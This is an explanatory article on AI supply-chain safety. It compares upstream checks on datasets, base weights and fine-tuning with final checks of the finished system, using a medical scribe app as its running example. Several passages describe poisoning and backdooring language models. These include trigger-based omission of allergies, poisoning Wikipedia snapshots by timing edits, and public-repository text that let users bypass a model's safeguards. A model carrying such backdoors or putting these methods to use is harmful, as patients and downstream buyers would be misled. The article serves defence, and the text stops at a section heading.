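# Moving AI safety checks upstream to data vendors, base-model suppliers and fine-tuners

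## How a model is built from other firms' data, weights and services

Most AI products contain parts from several organizations. One firm sells or publishes a dataset, another trains a general model, a third adapts that model to a particular trade, and a hospital or bank buys the result. Researchers call this network an AI supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the product of two decades of outsourcing. Researchers began to share open datasets instead of collecting their own, firms began to pay outside workers to label data, and after 2022 developers normally started from somebody else's model. The paper treats this outsourcing as a sign of a maturing industry, since specialists can usually do each job more cheaply.

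Other parties' work joins a model at three main entry points: data, base weights and fine-tuning. Anyone responsible for safety can choose between upstream checks, which take place at these entry points, and a final check, which tests the complete system just before or after somebody puts it into use. Both have their defenders, and the choice depends a good deal on what each party hands over.

### One app, from parts to use

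Hopkins and colleagues illustrate the supply chain with an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. Such products, usually called AI scribes, are now common. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 are in use across England's health service. In the example, Organization A trains a large language model. Organization B, the app developer, adapts it to medical notes with datasets from two unrelated hospitals, C and D. The app therefore has four contributors, not counting the firms that supplied A with data or computing.

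A model starts with training data, the examples it learns from. For a language model, these are mostly web pages, perhaps with some purchased collections. During training, software adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. For practical purposes the weights are the model, stored as large files that anyone with suitable hardware can run.

The weights then pass from A to B. Engineers use "base model" to mean a general model that others adapt, but Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) point out in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that a model is "base" or "fine-tuned" only relative to other models. For instance, LMSYS Org made the model Vicuna by training Meta's Llama further on a crowd-sourced dataset, and anybody could have built on Vicuna in turn. So the "base" model that B downloads may already contain several other parties' work.

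The hospitals give B transcripts of consultations, paired with the clinicians' notes. B uses them for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. This teaches the app what a referral letter looks like and what the local abbreviations mean. B can adjust all the base model's weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on file called an adapter. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) warn in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an adapter works reliably only with the exact version of the base model used in its training, and that no standard tool enforces the match.

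Often B never receives the weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the upstream provider supplies the base model and computing while the downstream firm contributes its data and expertise. In that arrangement, B sends the hospital records to A and gets access to a tuned model on A's computers. B can test the model but can't examine its weights.

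The model may also be quantized before it is sold, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, such as a server in a clinic's back office. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the quantized version usually keeps the original's name even though its numerical behavior differs, with measurable effects on tasks that need precise arithmetic. In a medical note, the obvious worry is that the doses could be wrong.

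The clinic at the end of the chain gets an app and a login, and it may have no way to find out which model the app uses. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes and could not get a version identifier from any of them, so they had to label their results by date.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data to change what a model learns. For example, somebody might post false drug advice on pages that A's web crawler will later collect. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this on The Pile, a popular training dataset. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the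 open benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical models. A check at the other end of the chain, which screened the models' outputs against a database of known medical relationships, caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. B's app could write accurate notes for almost everyone but leave out the allergies whenever a transcript mentions one particular clinic. A few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 earlier security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model, regardless of the dataset's size. They also describe a hypothetical attack through scribes, in which impostors book appointments and recite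 scripted histories, the scribe files the notes, and later models train on the records. They know of no precedent for this attack and rate their own confidence in it as low.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Several of the defenses against such faults rely on three tools from ordinary computer security.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so B can compute the hash of the file it downloaded and compare it with the one A published. This check gives little protection if the file and the published hash came from the same web page, because an intruder who can replace the file there can replace the hash too.

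Digital signatures deal with that problem. A keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is genuine. According to the *digital signature* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, a signature provides evidence of where the data came from and that they are intact, and it prevents the signer from credibly denying having signed. A thief with A's private key could sign as A, so this last property depends on good key management, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* notes.

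An attestation goes a step further. *Software attestations*, from the software supply-chain security project SLSA, defines it as an authenticated statement about a piece of software. A would sign a claim about the file, for example that A's own training cluster produced the weights with this hash from these four datasets. The signature establishes who made the claim but not whether it is true, which is unusually hard to check for trained models. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machine give different weights, so a mismatch doesn't show that the claim is false.

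### Four kinds of assurance

A buyer can seek confidence in a part in four ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Kind of assurance | What the buyer asks | A fault the buyer could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Does examining the item turn up a fault? | A backdoor whose trigger no tester happens to try |
| Chain of custody | Who has held the item since a given moment, and has it changed since? | Poisoned text that was already there at that moment |
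| Provenance | Who made the item, how, and from what inputs? | Errors in notes from a fully documented source |
| Supplier vetting | Is the sender competent and honest? | One bad file from a good firm |

Inspection ranges from reading a sample of hospital notes to running a set of tests on the weights. To check custody, B would compare hashes at each handover. Checking provenance requires records. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, lists what a training-data record should contain: the sources with exact versions, where each came from, hashes, token counts, and every processing step applied to the raw data.

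England's health service already has a form of supplier vetting for AI scribes. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced a registry of 19 suppliers, which must comply with standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection. The list has since grown to 30. However, suppliers certify themselves, and according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* page, the local NHS organization is responsible for all assurance and decisions. The registry shows a hospital that a firm has supplied evidence about itself, but the hospital still has to find out what is in the current release.

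An item can pass three of these and fail the fourth. Suppose hospital C sends B 50,000 notes. C is a respected teaching hospital, the file's hash matches the one C signed, and an accurate record lists the wards, the dates and the export program. But the export program has a bug that deletes the word "null" from test results. Stanciuc reports that a scribe in England made the same mistake with "null demyelination", which left a patient with a finding of nerve damage that the test had ruled out. C's file would pass vetting, custody and provenance checks, so someone has to compare the notes with the original results to find the error.

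Suppose an employee with access to B's storage replaces A's base weights with a copy that contains a backdoor. The copy does well in testing because no tester knows the trigger. A is still a reputable firm and its training record is still accurate, but the record describes the original file, which B no longer has. Comparing the copy's hash with the original's reveals the swap in minutes.

Hospital D may be honest, and its notes may be accurate and arrive intact, but provenance is the weak point if D obtained a third of them from a clinic whose patients never agreed to this use. A new data broker might invent a clean sample, a matching hash and a complete signed record, so B would have to look into the broker itself.

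### Tampering, carelessness and unlawful content

The faults in these cases differ in type as well as in where they arise, and a check that works for one type can be nearly useless against another.

Attackers sometimes tamper with the models and software that AI developers rely on. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, contained malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them. Early in 2026 attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a software library widely used by AI developers, and used it to steal cloud credentials. Because attackers can choose changes that the usual tests do not cover, it becomes more important to track who has held the files and to vet the people with access to them.

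Careless faults are far more common, and nobody is hiding them. Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through their three scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone. The exact rate is uncertain because it depends on the reviewer's standard. In a sample of notes, anywhere from 28% to 97% would fail. Even at the low end, a modest final check would find the problem, but not its cause. The researchers had no version identifiers and could not see inside the products, so they could not distinguish a weak base model from poor fine-tuning data.

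If one note in a hundred is faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty note. If a poisoner has altered one in 100,000, the chance of including an altered note falls to 0.3%.

A product trained on unlawful content may still work perfectly. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that underlies the image generator Stable Diffusion and many derived systems. In the notes app, the more likely problem is patient records that B had no right to use. Testing how well the app writes notes would not reveal either kind of content. Somebody has to examine the dataset or its paperwork, preferably before training, because deleting the source files afterward does not change the weights.

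### How upstream choices shape the finished product

Hopkins and colleagues compare a model built from several suppliers' work to a blended soup. Its parts don't stay separate, so a buyer can't check each one and add up the results. Given only B's finished model, nobody can easily work out which behavior came from A's training and which from hospital C's notes. B usually knows its direct suppliers but may know nothing about their suppliers. If A's training data and hospital C's dataset overlap, for example, the app may be overconfident on the overlapping cases, and B would have no reason to look for the problem.

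Researchers tested how far a supplier's decisions persist after fine-tuning. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and trained base models to name the type of bird, with a penalty for treating the two backgrounds differently. They then fine-tuned those models with separate penalties, producing over 10,000 models in all. The fine-tuned models did not reliably inherit the property built into the base model, and a downstream developer could undo it. However, a stronger upstream penalty worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness available downstream, and the supplier's choice of fairness rule mattered more than the fine-tuner's.

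A simplified mathematical model gives the reason. The authors treat fine-tuning as learning a new set of coefficients, *r*, on features that the base model has already fixed, and derive

*C*₁ · (ε_B / ε_A) ≤ ‖*r*‖ ≤ *C*₂ · η_B

Here ε_A is how much the base model still depends on the attribute that A wanted it to ignore, and ε_B is the same quantity after B's fine-tuning. η_B is the dependence on a second attribute, which B wants to keep small, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ vary with the models. If B undoes A's work, ε_B rises and increases the size of the coefficients, ‖*r*‖. This tends to raise η_B, which moves B further from its own goal.

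These were small image classifiers and the property was fairness, so the sizes of the effects should not carry over to a language model that writes medical notes. The direction of the effects is still a problem for both upstream and final checks. A test that A's base model passed is poor evidence about B's app, and in a final check B may discover a limitation that it cannot remove without changing supplier.

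Hopkins and colleagues' other study examines information passed down the chain, where each firm approximately explains its own model's outputs and the next firm combines that explanation with its own. They prove that the worst-case error can grow exponentially with the number of links, and in simulations the combined explanations became less accurate as chains grew longer and wider. They suggest caution about passing on information of any kind, but their proof depends on every firm adding a fresh estimation error. A summary of test results reworded at each handover could well degrade in this way, whereas a hash or a signed list of datasets can pass from A to B to the clinic unchanged.

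## The arguments for checking at the source and for checking the finished system

The case for upstream checks rests on four premises:

- Some faults are visible only at the source.
- One check can serve many buyers.
- A fault costs more to undo later.
- The checked item reaches the user unchanged.

Each holds for some parts and some faults and fails for others.

### Faults that are visible only at the source

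A buyer may find nothing wrong with a poisoned model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that when an attacker tampers with ordinary software, the change is in the code, where security tools can flag it. Poisoned training examples leave no separate code to flag, because the model learns from them along with all its other data. Hospital C, however, can read the notes in its own file before anyone trains on them and check whether its patients agreed to share them.

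But the source can be nearly as hard to inspect, since a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor. If 250 documents in a collection of a billion are poisoned, a reviewer would have to sample about 12 million at random to have a 95% chance of including even one, and would then have to recognize it as poisoned.

Some training data, such as text from public code repositories, also has no supplier to check it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend defenses at every stage, including monitoring after release, which makes sense if problems are hard to see at every stage.

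### One check for many buyers

If A tests its base model properly, every firm that builds on it can benefit. The potential gain is largest when many products depend on a few models. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a future in which a handful of coding agents write nearly all new American software, and one compromised agent therefore introduces security holes into banks, defense contractors and government agencies within weeks. A good check on that agent would protect all of these organizations.

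However, buyers use the same part in different ways. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a flat electric motor for cars, a project on which one of the authors advised. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use one or two motors to drive only the rear wheels. A car-safety standard, ISO 26262, allows engineers to analyze such a part as a "safety element out of context", meaning without a particular car in mind. But in the authors' experience, covering every possible arrangement is harder than analyzing one actual design.

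A base model has far more possible uses than a motor, and one that is fine for drafting letters may be dangerous for calculating children's medicine doses. A supplier therefore can't give everyone a general verdict of "safe", though it can share the result of a narrow check, such as whether the file contains known malicious code.

### The cost of late repairs

Software engineers have long believed that a fault becomes much more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a project. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this rule to a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm and his related work, which drew on large projects from the 1970s. At a later series of industry workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that fixing a fault after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early. Nobody published the underlying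 data, so the ratios can't be confirmed.

Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort needed for late fixes. All the teams used the same development method, promoted by the employer of two of the authors, and teams that use it may be more disciplined than most. Still, their explanation is plausible. The rule that late fixes take more effort dates from the days of punch cards, and modern tools make it much easier to find a wrong assumption and change the code that depends on it.

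Trained weights are more like the punch cards. If B discovers a bad record after fine-tuning, it may have to train again, and Hopkins and colleagues warn that a problem in A's model may force B to change supplier. This argument is based on how models work, since Menzies and colleagues studied conventional software projects. It doesn't apply to every fault. If the scribe occasionally leaves a dose out of a note, B can add a rule that compares each note with the transcript, without changing the weights.

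### Items that change after the check

A matching hash shows that B received the file A checked, but B usually wants to change that file. Fine-tuning and quantization both produce new weights, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards A built in.

The premise works better for facts about the past. Later training can't change whether C's patients agreed to share their records, where a dataset came from, or when a vendor collected it. It can change a model's behavior, so a test supports a claim such as "this model never recommends a dose" only for the version tested.

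Sometimes an item changes by accident. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a case at MIT, where computers called gateways passed data between several local networks. At each hop, the network verified a checksum, a short number computed from the data much as a hash is. Programmers knew about these checks and assumed that their files would arrive intact.

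But the checksums protected data only while it traveled between gateways. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. The checksums worked as designed but could not detect these errors, which over time corrupted the source files of an operating system. The owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

### The end-to-end argument

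Saltzer and colleagues use the gateway story to support a general principle about where safeguards belong in a computer system. Their main example is "careful file transfer", moving a file from one computer's disk to another's without damage. The first computer reads the file and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and the second computer reassembles the file and writes it to disk. The transfer can fail because a disk returns bad data, a program makes a copying mistake, memory fails for a moment, the network loses a packet, or either machine crashes halfway.

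A designer could strengthen every step of a file transfer separately, or let the steps run and check the result. In the second approach, the receiving computer reads the finished copy back from its own disk, calculates a checksum and sends it to the sending computer, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. This catches damage from any step, including damage that the designer never anticipated. A flawless network would remove only one of the dangers, so the program would still need the final comparison. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" states that "correct file transmission is assured by the end-to-end checksum and retry", however reliable the network is.

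"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" does give intermediate checks a role, which is to save time. Suppose a network loses one packet in every hundred. A file of 100 packets then arrives complete on 37% of attempts and needs about three tries on average, but a file of 1,000 packets would need more than 20,000. Even imperfect error correction inside the network makes the larger transfer practical. The paper calls the effort spent on it "an engineering tradeoff based on performance, rather than a requirement for correctness". It adds that a check inside the network can take more time than it saves, because it slows every application and the network may have less information than the application about what matters.

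They also accept safeguards inside the network that serve a different purpose. If the network encrypts all traffic automatically, a misbehaving program can't send out readable secrets. The final comparison would never detect such a leak, because a leaked file can arrive intact. Unlawful training data poses a similar problem for B.

Much of this applies to AI. A's tests can spare B from building on a hopeless model, but B still has to test the scribe. However, B has no exact test for whether the scribe is safe, while the computers can check a copied file against the original's checksum. A failed file transfer is also easy to repeat, whereas B may need another round of training if the scribe fails.

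The dangers on the paper's list are also all accidents, but an attacker who knows how the final check works can design a fault to pass it. Rickard notes in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark published a follow-up in 2000 about an Internet whose users might not care about one another's interests.

Saltzer and colleagues describe the argument as a guideline with exceptions. In a live phone call, the network can let a damaged packet through because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. Someone playing back a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy inside the network matters more. Likewise, the less B can do about a fault it finds, the more it needs A to have caught it.

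### Food safety and the weakness of testing the finished product

The food industry used to rely mainly on testing finished products, and the US space program exposed the weakness of this approach. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the team that developed food for the Gemini flights tested finished products thoroughly and destroyed one batch after another when it found irregularities. The trade publication Food Safety reports that manufacturers had to use up so much food in testing to prove it safe that little was left for the astronauts.

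For the Apollo flights, Paul Lachance of NASA and Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at the food company Pillsbury, instead examined each production process for points where a hazard could enter and decided how to control it there. Their system became known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, or HACCP. US regulators applied it to low-acid canned food in 1973 and later to seafood, juice, meat and poultry.

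A critical control point is a step at which the producer can and must prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. The National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods' *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) uses frozen cooked beef patties as an example. Raw beef may carry *Salmonella* or dangerous strains of *E. coli*, and cooking kills them. A factory might require every patty to stay at 155°F for 16 seconds, and set limits on the oven's temperature and humidity, the speed of the belt and the thickness of the meat. Staff can monitor these factors while the line is running.

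Laboratory tests for bacteria are slower and easily miss low levels of contamination, because detecting it reliably would take too many samples. The committee warns that inadequate sampling can create "a false sense of security". It concludes that an effective HACCP system needs little testing of the end product.

HACCP favors prevention over sampling, but it doesn't always favor checks at the supplier. The rule is to control a hazard at the step that can remove it. Cooking comes late in the making of a patty, and the committee also lists testing products for metal as a possible critical control point. It treats vetting ingredient suppliers as groundwork that should be in place before the plan begins. A producer also can't simply copy another producer's plan. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three North American plants, and NASA reports that each has its own plan.

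No known treatment reliably removes poisoned data from a training set, whereas food scientists can calculate how much heat will kill a given number of bacteria. The evidence that HACCP made food safer is also less clear than its reputation suggests. A US food regulator told NASA that the benefit is hard to quantify because health authorities got better at detecting outbreaks while the industry was getting better at preventing them.

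### A small model of the remaining risk

File transfer and beef patties lead to opposite advice largely because one has an excellent final check and the other has a poor one. A simple model makes the comparison easier. It needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the supplier's part is faulty.
- *q* is the probability that later steps add a fault.
- *u* is the share of the supplier's faults that the upstream check catches.
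- *f* is the share of all faults that the final check catches.

Assume that somebody fixes every fault that a check catches, and that *p* and *q* are small enough to ignore the chance of both faults in one system. The residual risk, meaning the probability that a fault reaches the user, is then:

- *p*(1 − *u*) + *q* with the upstream check alone
- (*p* + *q*)(1 − *f*) with the final check alone
- (*p*(1 − *u*) + *q*)(1 − *f*) with both, if they miss faults independently

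The upstream check alone is better than the final check alone if it catches more faults in total, which happens when *pu* is greater than (*p* + *q*)*f*.

As an example with invented numbers, let *p* = 0.02, *u* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3, so that the upstream check is twice as good at finding the faults it looks for.

| Faults added later (*q*) | No check | Upstream alone | Final alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
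| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.0126 |
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.0196 |
| 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.0266 |

The upstream check does better than the other check in the top row and worse in the bottom row. The only difference between the rows is that B's own work adds more faults in the bottom one.

Even a perfect upstream check leaves a risk of *q*, but a perfect final check leaves none. The careful file transfer has a nearly perfect final check, with *f* almost equal to 1. When food is sampled for a rare pathogen, *f* is close to zero.

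A single value of *f* can be misleading, however, because a check may catch most careless errors but hardly any deliberate ones. Tests often miss backdoors, so even a modest upstream check may be the better choice for a backdoor in A's weights. Checking A's weights can't catch a mistake that B makes during fine-tuning. B should do the calculation separately for each kind of fault that matters to it.

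### Sharing the cost among buyers

If *n* buyers equally split the cost *K* of an upstream check, each pays *K*/*n*, but each has to pay for its own final check.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fault costs a buyer $2 million, the upstream check costs $200,000 in total, and a final check costs each buyer $20,000. In the bottom row of the table, the final check gives better protection. It prevents an expected loss of $30,000 per buyer, for a net gain of $10,000, while the upstream check prevents only $24,000. The upstream check would cost a single buyer far more than it saves, but with 15 buyers sharing the cost it is better value than the final check. With 100 buyers it costs $2,000 each, for a net gain of $22,000. Adding the final check would then prevent another $22,800 of expected losses per buyer for $20,000, a further net gain of only $2,800. Whether A would run a thorough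 check depends partly on who pays the auditor.

Sharing A's check also means that any fault it misses reaches all 100 buyers at once. The average loss per buyer is unchanged, but a hospital system that uses ten different scribes could have all ten fail on the same day.

On the other hand, buyers of the same part can help each other. If ten buyers test it independently and each has a 30% chance of finding a fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one will find it. This helps the others only if the buyer that finds the fault tells them. The tests must also differ, since ten firms running the same public benchmark will learn little more than one firm would.

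### Parts that are harmful only together

In the model, a fault begins either in the supplier's part or in a later step, but some harms begin in neither. Suppose hospital C removes the names from its notes but leaves in the appointment times, and a scheduling company supplies B with a list of names and times but no medical details. Neither file is an identifiable medical record by itself, but anyone who has both can use the times to match names to notes.

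Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formally proves that two AI agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example has three capabilities, two of them harmless and the third a forbidden one that requires both. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In 900 records of AI tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several things at once. That figure covers ordinary dependencies, so it shows that the structure is common but not how often it is dangerous.

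The number of combinations also grows quickly. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) considers skills, which are add-on packages that give an AI agent new capabilities, and counts every order in which an agent could use those capabilities. A skill with two capabilities has four possible sequences, so a reviewer who vets two such skills separately considers eight. If the skills have no capabilities in common, an agent with both has 64 possible sequences, 56 of which appear in neither review.

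*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes a short proof that a supplier cannot, in general, certify each part as safe to combine with other certified parts. Suppose one transcription program writes 3 April as 3/4 and another writes it as 4/3, and there are two booking programs, each of which expects one of these formats. Each transcription program works with one booking program but causes the other to book the wrong day. If a certifier approves all four programs, it lets the bad pairs through, and if it rejects any of them, it rejects a sound program. A written statement of the date format would solve this particular problem, but only if someone had anticipated that the formats might differ.

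In the model, these harms belong in *q*, because no inspection of a single part can find them. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate this with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the case a crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a passing moment of stress. This can happen even if every part works as intended. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the same point about industrial disasters, which can happen even when every component meets its specification.

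A final check at least tests the right thing, the finished system. But testers will find the problem only if they think to include a test case involving a mildly stressed employee. Neumann and Singh add that testing only the finished product reveals the outcome but not how it came about, so they want auditors to examine the connections between parts as well.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

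The formula for using both checks multiplies by (1 − *f*), which assumes that the final check is as good at catching the faults that A missed as any others. But if A and B use the same benchmark, or the same AI model as a judge, the final check may miss the same faults. In the worst case, it catches none of the faults that A missed, and the residual risk becomes *p*(1 − *u*) + *q*(1 − *f*). In the top row of the table, this raises the risk with both checks from 0.0126 to 0.015. The pair is still better than either check alone, because the final check still catches faults that B introduced.

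Wrongly assuming that the two checks miss faults independently matters much more when the checks look excellent. Suppose each catches 99% of the supplier's faults. One fault in 10,000 gets past both if their misses are independent, but one in 100 does if they miss the same faults.

McDermid and colleagues use the traditional safety engineering term "common mode failure" for systems that fail in the same way at the same time. They expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations. They are particularly skeptical of safety arguments that rely on one AI to check another, unless the second is a different model with different training data. Kroll and colleagues object that organizations often multiply small failure probabilities, sometimes taken straight from the component's manufacturer, and then ignore the tiny result. B would do the same if it accepted A's claimed detection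 rate and multiplied it by its own.

### Uses that the supplier could not foresee

A can measure *u* only for the faults and uses it thinks of. If B uses the model for something else, *u* may be far lower. With the numbers in the top row, the upstream check must catch more than 45% of the supplier's faults to do better than the final check. If *u* falls from 60% to 20% in a children's clinic, the residual risk rises from 0.018 to 0.026, and the final check becomes the better choice.

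Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8 and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence that it was safe. The record was genuine, but the subsystem had key differences in the MAX, and nobody told the pilots about them. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

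Something similar happened with Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, which reused the inertial reference system, the equipment that tracks a rocket's motion, from the slower-accelerating Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board advised building a test facility with as much real equipment as possible, feeding it realistic data and simulating the complete system before any mission, which amounts to an expensive final check.

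McDermid and colleagues suggest that a supplier that doesn't know the final use can still help by telling its customers how its model tends to fail. Each customer can then work out what those failures would mean in its own setting. For example, a developer who knows that a driving model copes badly with unfamiliar surroundings can check whether road signs differ between France and Germany. They describe this as a research problem, because today's general descriptions of AI failures are too vague for the purpose. If A's warnings raised B's detection rate from 30% to 50%, the modelled risk with the final check alone (bottom row) would fall from 0.035 to 0.025, even if A fixed no faults.

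## Chain of custody for datasets and weights

An upstream check protects a downstream developer only if the developer trains on the same file that was checked. The evidence for this is a chain of custody, which records who has held the file since a given moment and shows that it has not changed since then.

A digital file is unchanged if every bit is the same, and a hash can be used to check this. Suppose hospital C computes the hash *h* = *H*(*x*₀) of its notes, *x*₀, on 1 March, and B receives a file *x*₁ in June. If *H*(*x*₁) = *h*, then *x*₁ is almost certainly identical to *x*₀, because nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

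A matching hash shows only that the item hasn't changed since 1 March. C's notes, for example, would match their own hash even though the "null" is missing. Similarly, an intact seal on a cargo container can't show what the packers put inside. A custody claim therefore needs to state when it starts, and it is more useful if somebody examined the item at that point.

An attacker can poison a dataset by editing its source shortly before it is copied. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of its English articles twice a month, and many developers train on these copies because the site forbids them to crawl its live pages. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that they could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the copying program would reach a particular article. A malicious edit made just before then ends up in the published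 copy, even if volunteers undo it an hour later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to reduce the figure.

If a copy of Wikipedia includes a bad edit, everyone who downloads it gets the same bad text with a matching hash, so bad edits have to be corrected before the copy is hashed. Carlini and colleagues calculate that Wikipedia would catch about 90% of bad edits if it held each copy for a day and applied trusted editors' corrections, compared with 50% if it held each copy for five minutes.

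### A handover, step by step

Suppose C sends B 200 files of notes. C's software hashes each file and lists the names and hashes in a document called a manifest. C signs the manifest with its private key and sends it with the files. B then does four things:

1. B confirms the signature with C's public key, which it obtained separately.
2. B hashes every file it received and compares the results with the manifest.
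3. B looks for files that are missing or that the manifest doesn't list.
4. B logs the date, the manifest's hash, the result and the name of the person responsible.

If B passes the notes to a labeling contractor, the contractor repeats these steps. If someone later finds an altered file, B can use the logs to identify the two handovers between which it changed.

C signs the whole list of files instead of each file so that B can detect a mix of files from different releases. With separate signatures, an intruder could combine this year's weights with last year's adapter, and both would pass. Even with the list signed, an intruder could send a complete older release with its own valid signature, so B should also check the version.

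Developers can use an existing standard format for models from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. It consists of a list of hashes and one signature over the list. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software that signs and verifies models of any size. NVIDIA uses the format for every model it hosts in its NGC catalog. Weight files can be very large, so the software can also list hashes for pieces of a file, according to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing*.

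### Merkle trees for large datasets

A plain list of hashes becomes awkward for a very large dataset. With 5.5 billion images and 32 bytes per hash, the hashes alone take up 176 gigabytes, and a user needs the whole signed list to check a single image.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the hashes. Suppose C has only four notes, with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. C hashes them in pairs, which gives *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄). C then hashes those two together to get the root, *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), and signs it. To prove that the third note belongs to the signed set, C sends B the note along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. B hashes the note to get *h*₃, hashes that with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, hashes *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄, and checks whether the result matches the signed root.

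The number of extra hashes grows by one each time the dataset doubles. C's 50,000 notes need 16 of them, or 512 bytes, and 5.5 billion images need 33, or about a kilobyte. Correcting a note also takes little computation, because C recomputes only that note's hash and the 16 above it.

Trees are also faster to compute on parallel hardware, because thousands of processors can hash different blocks at the same time. An ordinary hash function has to work through a file in order, since each step needs the result of the previous one.

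### Checking items as they are loaded

A developer may verify a file on arrival and still train on an altered copy, because someone can change the file on the developer's own disk. Insider sabotage is a realistic worry, since an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged the company's models in 2024.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) tried to close the gap with *Sentry*, which checks models and datasets as they enter the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training. Without special software, these checks are slow enough that a busy team might skip them. An ordinary processor (CPU) took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and is tiny by current standards. Sentry builds a Merkle tree on the GPU, and its fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU. The gains were smallest for SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

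Datasets are harder to check at this stage than weights. Training software normally shuffles the records and may mix notes from C and D in one batch, so a hash that depends on their order would never match. Sentry instead uses a lattice hash, which turns each record's hash into a row of numbers and adds the rows column by column, discarding any overflow. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the software can keep one running total for C and another for D, and compare each with the total that the hospital signed. If a patient withdraws consent, C subtracts that note's numbers and signs the new total, without reprocessing the other 49,999 notes.

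In a test on small images loaded 32 at a time, authentication took 41% of the data-processing time on an ordinary processor and 13% with Sentry. However, the total is complete only after the last record has gone through, so if somebody has altered one of C's notes, B finds out after the model has trained on it once, unless B runs through the data beforehand. Sentry also does not check whether the supplier signed the right files, and it runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs.

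### Datasets published as lists of links

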